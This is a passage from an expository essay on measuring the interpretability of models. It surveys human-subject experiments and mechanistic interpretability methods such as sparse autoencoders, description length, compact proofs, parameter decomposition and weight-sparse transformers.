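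In another experiment, the researchers told people how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 films out of 995, and another for 29 out of 55. The success rates are almost the same, but the first is much more reliable. People preferred rules with higher success rates and ignored the number of films. This is risky because longer rules often cover fewer cases, and their high success rates can be due to noise. People may therefore be most convinced by the kind of rule that a statistician using AIC or BIC would reject.

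### Asking people how well they understood

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them. Asking would have been enough in the copying experiment, where the formulas that people rated as difficult were nearly always the ones they got wrong. The Java programmers also judged their own difficulties well. After leaving the scanner, they sorted the programs into piles by complexity, and their rankings had a correlation of −0.77 with the share of correct answers. None of the four main complexity measures had a correlation nearly as strong.

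In the alien experiments, by contrast, people rated the explanations that took them longer as harder to use, although they were about as accurate with them. Lage and colleagues warn that the ratings may partly reflect how the workers were paid, because finishing faster earned them more per hour.

Confidence was an even weaker guide in the apartment experiments. In the first, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely. The repeat did not show a clear difference in confidence. Ratings seem most useful when people have just tried the task that matters. Someone who finds a model's predictions easy to calculate may still miss a bad one.

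### What experts see as one unit

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but one item can contain a lot of information. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which people who recognize the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember as three items instead of nine letters. Similarly, a physicist can remember Newton's law of gravitation as one familiar formula.

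Most of these experiments removed such advantages on purpose. The formulas used arbitrary letters, the rules concerned aliens, and the Java programs lacked the context that would normally suggest what they did. This makes different kinds of complexity easier to compare, but the results apply mainly to people meeting a model for the first time. Even then, one of the students in the scanner used prior knowledge to guess from a list of square numbers that the program would involve square roots.

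People who know a subject may prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models for two data sets. The students found larger models easier to understand for data about labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller ones for data about contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. They preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute, for and against. An expert can read a long list quickly if every item is familiar, and will notice if something important is missing.

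The organisers of the symbolic regression competition that de Franca and colleagues analysed tried to take this into account. In one part, programs had to find formulas for predicting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State. A specialist in infectious diseases rated the best formulas from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and the final score combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. The ratings came from only one person and measured trust, which is not the same as understanding. Still, a specialist who knows what the variables represent can at least consider whether a formula makes sense for an epidemic, which nobody can do for a formula like 0.2t + uy without knowing what the letters mean.

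## How the criteria enter definitions of interpretability for neural networks

The people in these experiments could read a whole formula, rule or short program, but nobody can read the billions of weights in a language model that way. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study how a trained network computes its outputs, so the mechanism they look for is inside the network, not in nature. They need an explanation much shorter than the list of weights. Many explanations are possible, and which one looks best depends partly on how the researcher measures simplicity.

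### Three measures and a disputed network

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on four philosophical accounts of explanation to list what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They give most weight to simplicity, to correct predictions about new cases, and to being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log P(data given E) − k(E)

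where k is some measure of complexity. Statisticians will recognise this. If k is the number of fitted parameters and the logarithm is natural, the expression is AIC multiplied by −½. If k is a length in nats, it is minus the length of a two-part message. So everything depends on the choice of k.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures of simplicity and note that these measures can rank explanations differently. *Parsimony* is the number of entities that an explanation postulates. *Conciseness* is the explanation's length in bits, given what the reader already knows. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation.

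Suppose a network answers a million yes-or-no questions. A single look-up table could explain its answers, and 20 rules of 100 bits each might explain them too. The table is more parsimonious because it is one entity, but the rules are far more concise because they take 2,000 bits instead of a million. An explanation can also be long and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. If the answers were the first million binary digits of π, the table would still take a million bits to write out, but a short program could generate it.

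A complete record of the network's calculations is also a kind of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is perfectly accurate and easy to test. But it is as complex as the network itself, and it is easy to vary, since changing one weight slightly usually makes no difference.

Their example of a real dispute concerns a small network that combines permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, the network has to predict the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a reordering.

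Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron is tuned to a group of reorderings, such as all those that move the first object to third place. If the correct answer is in the group, the neuron stays close to zero. Otherwise it shifts the network's confidence towards answers outside the group. Together the neurons rule out every answer but the correct one.

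The observations behind the two mechanisms are consistent, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the mechanisms themselves inconsistent. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in the neurons of every network they examined. They argue that neither account was complete, because the matrix account did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication and the group account did not specify which of many possible weights the network would use.

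Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices shuffle a small set of points, with at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points. This explains why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another that would also work, even though the two are equally simple when measured by matrix size. The more common kind can work with five points, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

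They tested the explanations by turning each into a *compact proof*, a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than it takes to try every input. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee, a faster program or both. They trained 100 networks. Trying all 14,400 pairs of reorderings took 2.2 seconds per network, while the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on groups guaranteed nothing for any network.

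In many of the failed cases, Wu and colleagues could see that the network did not match their explanation. But they warn that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may lose some of its content. The method also measures simplicity by computing time, which is closer to the computational criterion of Barceló and colleagues than to any simplicity a reader would notice.

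### Counting active features

Most interpretability work on language models starts from their activity rather than their weights. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. Each number usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining them one at a time reveals little.

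A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the list as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Here x is the list of activations, and each d is a fixed list of the same length, called a feature. Each z gives the strength of one feature, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. Training typically minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, the same penalty the lasso uses. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "French text".

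Researchers use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability because human ratings are slow to collect and a training program can't optimise them directly. But a sparsity penalty only discourages active features. It doesn't limit the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features for the same accuracy. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text would need only one active feature at a time, but it would explain nothing.

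Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest minimising description length instead. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, somebody can send the description of one token in about

L₀(B + log₂ D) bits

The log₂ D is there because the sender has to say which features are active. With 7 bits per number, their examples for GPT-2 are:

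| Description | Active numbers | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every text of 128 tokens | 1 | About 10⁶⁰² | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last case, but they multiplied B by log₂ D where their formula adds the two. With the corrected figure, the typical autoencoder still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin, and it has the advantage of being allowed to lose seven per cent of the variance in the activations. The stronger objection to the last dictionary is that it is too long for any computer to store, and the formula leaves out its length.

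The formula also shows when a dictionary should have separate features for combinations. Suppose ten per cent of tokens are in French and ten per cent are about sport. One dictionary has a feature for each topic and uses both for French sports reports. Another adds a third feature for French sports reports and reserves the first two for everything else. The two reconstruct the activations equally well. If we encode each feature separately, the averages per token are:

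| Dictionary | Active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Three features, 1 per cent of tokens in both topics | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Three features, 8 per cent of tokens in both topics | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The third feature always reduces the number of active features, so a researcher who only wants sparsity will add it, but it reduces the description length only if the combination is common. Interpretability researchers use the term *feature splitting* when many such narrow features appear. In one model, they found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

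Ayonrinde and colleagues require each feature to be encoded separately, even though this may use extra bits when topics are related, because they want people to be able to understand each feature without checking the others. They allow one exception, for features that form a hierarchy. If half of all passages mention animals and half of those mention birds, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per passage. Sending "animal" first and then, only if it applies, whether the animal is a bird takes 1.5 bits, although it increases the average number of active features from 0.5 to 0.75.

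The researchers tried their criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders of different sizes that reconstructed the images equally well. In the smaller autoencoders, where many features were active at once, the features were fragments of digits. In the largest, they were nearly whole digits, much like the training examples. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these in size, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result rests on the researchers' own impression of the features. They did not test whether people could use the features to predict anything.

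A short description of the activations can also miss what the network does with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some features in a sparse autoencoder may hardly affect the network's output, so an explanation can include or omit them freely, which makes the explanation easy to vary.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the weights that do the computing. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the network's original weights. They want as few components as possible to matter for any one input, and each component to be simple. Without this last requirement, the whole network could count as one component, which would be parsimonious but useless as an explanation.

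Braun and colleagues measure the simplicity of a component by the rank of its matrices. In a matrix of rank one, every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. Such a matrix detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but 1,536 numbers can describe it if its rank is one. Their method is therefore designed to give a short description of the components used on each input.

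The tests used small networks whose parts were already known. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden numbers, so its weight matrix has two rows and five columns. Its natural parts are the five columns, one for each input. The method found them with almost exactly the right directions, though about 11 per cent too small. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could have found at most two parts. Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function, but some components also helped compute a second function.

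This first method needed a full-sized copy of the network for every component, and the user had to guess how many components each input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used rank-one pieces of single matrices instead. For each input, small helper networks give every piece an importance between 0 and 1. The program multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so it may shrink a piece with an importance of 0.3 to as little as 30 per cent of its size. It trains the pieces so that the output stays nearly the same despite this shrinking, while a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible.

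This is a demanding test of an explanation, because if the helper networks rate 1,000 pieces as irrelevant to an input, shrinking or removing any combination of them should not damage the output. Random trials can miss a harmful combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the combination that damages the output most and train against it.

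With this change, Bushnaq and colleagues could decompose a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had roles that people could describe. Some of the computations ran across several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, so explaining each head separately would have missed them. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that on larger models the pieces become uninterpretable and work poorly for editing.

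### Training a network to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has just a few connections.

They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. They called what remained a circuit and measured interpretability by its number of connections. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

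One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. Removing everything outside the circuits left performance on the tasks intact, but removing only the circuits ruined it.

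There is clearer evidence that researchers understood the model's circuit for closing brackets. The model works out how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

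Researchers have closely studied at most three circuits in weight-sparse transformers, and Gao and colleagues chose these because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models can be understood individually, unlike those in dense models.

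Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the best dense ones, and they have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code.

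They found that making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability. The number of non-zero weights stays the same, but the model's description gets longer, because it takes roughly log₂ N bits to specify where each non-zero weight is among N possible places. For a million non-zero weights, going from ten million places to a billion adds nearly seven million bits. The larger model therefore has simpler circuits but a longer description, so a researcher who chose the model with the shortest total description would choose the less interpretable one.

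### Wiring, parts and meaning

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis et al.) compares methods by how closely they have to follow the original network. Some methods replace the network one layer at a time, so they cannot find a part that spans several layers. Others only have to reproduce the network's overall behaviour, so they can find more natural parts, but those parts are harder to locate in the original. Gao's sparse models are at the far end of this range, because studying one explains a new network rather than an existing one.

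Gauderis and colleagues want explanations made of parts whose meanings combine into the meaning of the whole. A label for a part has to agree with what that part does, and the explanation has to contain enough detail to rebuild each part approximately. "A mathematical function" is true of every part but fails this test. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the lowest total of

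wiring + parts + interpretation

The wiring is a diagram of which parts connect to which. The parts are measured by the number of bits needed to describe what each one computes. Interpretation is the work of relating the parts to concepts people have, and it is also measured in bits.

Their own example is a model that uses 64 input features to recognise two kinds of animal and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire. As a single block, the model takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three parts reduces this to 1,824, but the part that recognises colours still receives a signal from the part that helps to recognise animals. Removing that unnecessary connection brings the total to 1,744. In this case, the most compressed version, which separates animals from colours, is also easier to understand.

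They need not. Call the cost of wiring and parts R and the cost of interpretation I. If somebody restructures a model without changing what it computes, its total goes from R₁ + I₁ to R₂ + I₂. The new total is no higher than the old one exactly when

R₁ − R₂ ≥ I₂ − I₁

Gauderis and colleagues call this the *parsimony criterion*. The number of bits saved on wiring and parts must at least equal any extra bits used for interpretation.

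Suppose a café uses a model to forecast its sales of eight drinks from eight inputs, such as the temperature and the day of the week. The model has one part for each drink, and each part has eight weights that are a blend of the same two lists. A programmer can replace the eight parts with two without changing the forecasts. The first part uses the two lists to turn the inputs into two numbers, and the second blends those numbers into eight forecasts.

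With the same prices for weights, parts and wires, and invented prices for interpretation, the costs in bits are:

| Cost | Eight parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 384 | 80 |
| Parts | 512 | 256 |
| Interpretation | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 1,056 | 1,136 |

"Expected sales of tea" is a short label, so interpreting the original parts takes few bits. The two new numbers each mix all eight inputs, and the café's manager has no word for either. The programmer has cut 560 bits from the wiring and parts but added 640 bits of interpretation, so the explanation is worse.

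The result depends on what the manager already knows. If the two numbers turn out to be demand for cold drinks and demand for breakfast, interpreting the new parts might take only 60 bits, and the total would fall to 396. Similarly, rapidity simplifies the explanation of how speeds combine only for people who already know the concept.

Nobody can reliably measure how hard a model is to interpret, so Gauderis and colleagues look for conditions under which researchers can ignore this difficulty. They assume that whenever the code gives one version of a model a shorter description than another, people find that version at least as easy to interpret. Compression then makes the left side of the criterion zero or more and the right side zero or less, so the criterion always holds, but the café's code doesn't satisfy the assumption.

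Building such a code requires knowing already which models people find easier. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving short codes to structures that are sparse, hierarchical or low in dimension. They base this on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its data. They point out that their proofs do not assume the conjecture. But without it, there is little reason to expect that a given code meets the condition. In the experiments with rules about aliens, naming a repeated condition slowed people down, although a short code would use such names.

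Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest explanation is never longer than the total, because anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the interpretation can work out the explanation from them. But the shortest explanation may be much shorter than the total, so reducing the total does not prove that the explanation has become shorter too.

Compression can also leave the connections between a model's parts too complex to understand. If a model has a huge number of tiny parts, no reader can put them back together. Gauderis and colleagues argue that this is avoidable, citing the result that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. This result keeps the diagram from growing exponentially, but it still allows a diagram with a million connections.

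### Symmetries instead of lengths

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero and colleagues propose that a model is interpretable if it has four symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves something important the same, as tilting an orbit leaves Newton's law of gravitation the same. Gauderis and colleagues match each symmetry with something in their own framework:

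- *Inference equivariance* corresponds to their rule that interpretations must respect the way parts combine. Translating a model's inputs into human terms and reasoning from those should give the same answer as running the model and translating its output. A bank clerk who hears "steady job and savings" and adds 5 points to 4 should approve the same loan as the computer.
- *Information invariance* corresponds to keeping the description of the wiring and parts short.
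- *Concept-closure invariance* corresponds to keeping the cost of interpretation low.
- *Structural invariance* corresponds to separating the diagram of a model from what its parts compute.

The matches are loose, because a symmetry either holds or fails, while length varies by degree. This makes symmetries useful for designing a new model, since the designer can build them in and check that they hold. Gauderis and colleagues object that symmetries are hard to apply to an already trained network, because nothing guarantees that it has them. Under their own definition, such a network can still be more or less interpretable.

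That is a fair objection from people who study trained networks, but the strict approach has the advantage that a symmetry test does not require assigning a number of bits to every weight and wire, so nobody can change the result by changing those numbers. Somebody still has to choose the human terms, and a clerk and a statistician might choose different ones.

The table compares the definitions, including compact proofs, which measure explanations that other methods have produced.

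| Definition of a good explanation or model | What it counts | What it leaves out | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | Active features per token | The size of the dictionary, and what the network does with the features | Statistics: few non-zero terms |
| Sparse autoencoder with the shortest description (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | Bits needed to send the active features | What the network does with the features, and whether people recognise them | Description length, shared by statistics and computer science |
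| Compact proof (Wu and colleagues) | Computing time, for a given guarantee of accuracy | Whether a person can follow the proof | Computer science: the cost of answering questions |
| Parameter decomposition (Braun and colleagues) | Components needed per input, and their rank | Whether people have concepts for the components | Computer science: simple parts, with sparsity from statistics |
| Weight-sparse network (Gao and colleagues) | Connections in the circuit for each task | The length of the whole model, and behaviour outside the chosen tasks | Statistics: few non-zero weights, with weakly connected parts from computer science |
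| Compositional interpretation (Gauderis and colleagues) | Bits for wiring, parts and interpretation | A way to measure the cost of interpretation | Computer science: composition, measured by description length |
| Four symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues) | Nothing; each symmetry holds or fails | Degrees of interpretability | Physics: a few general principles |
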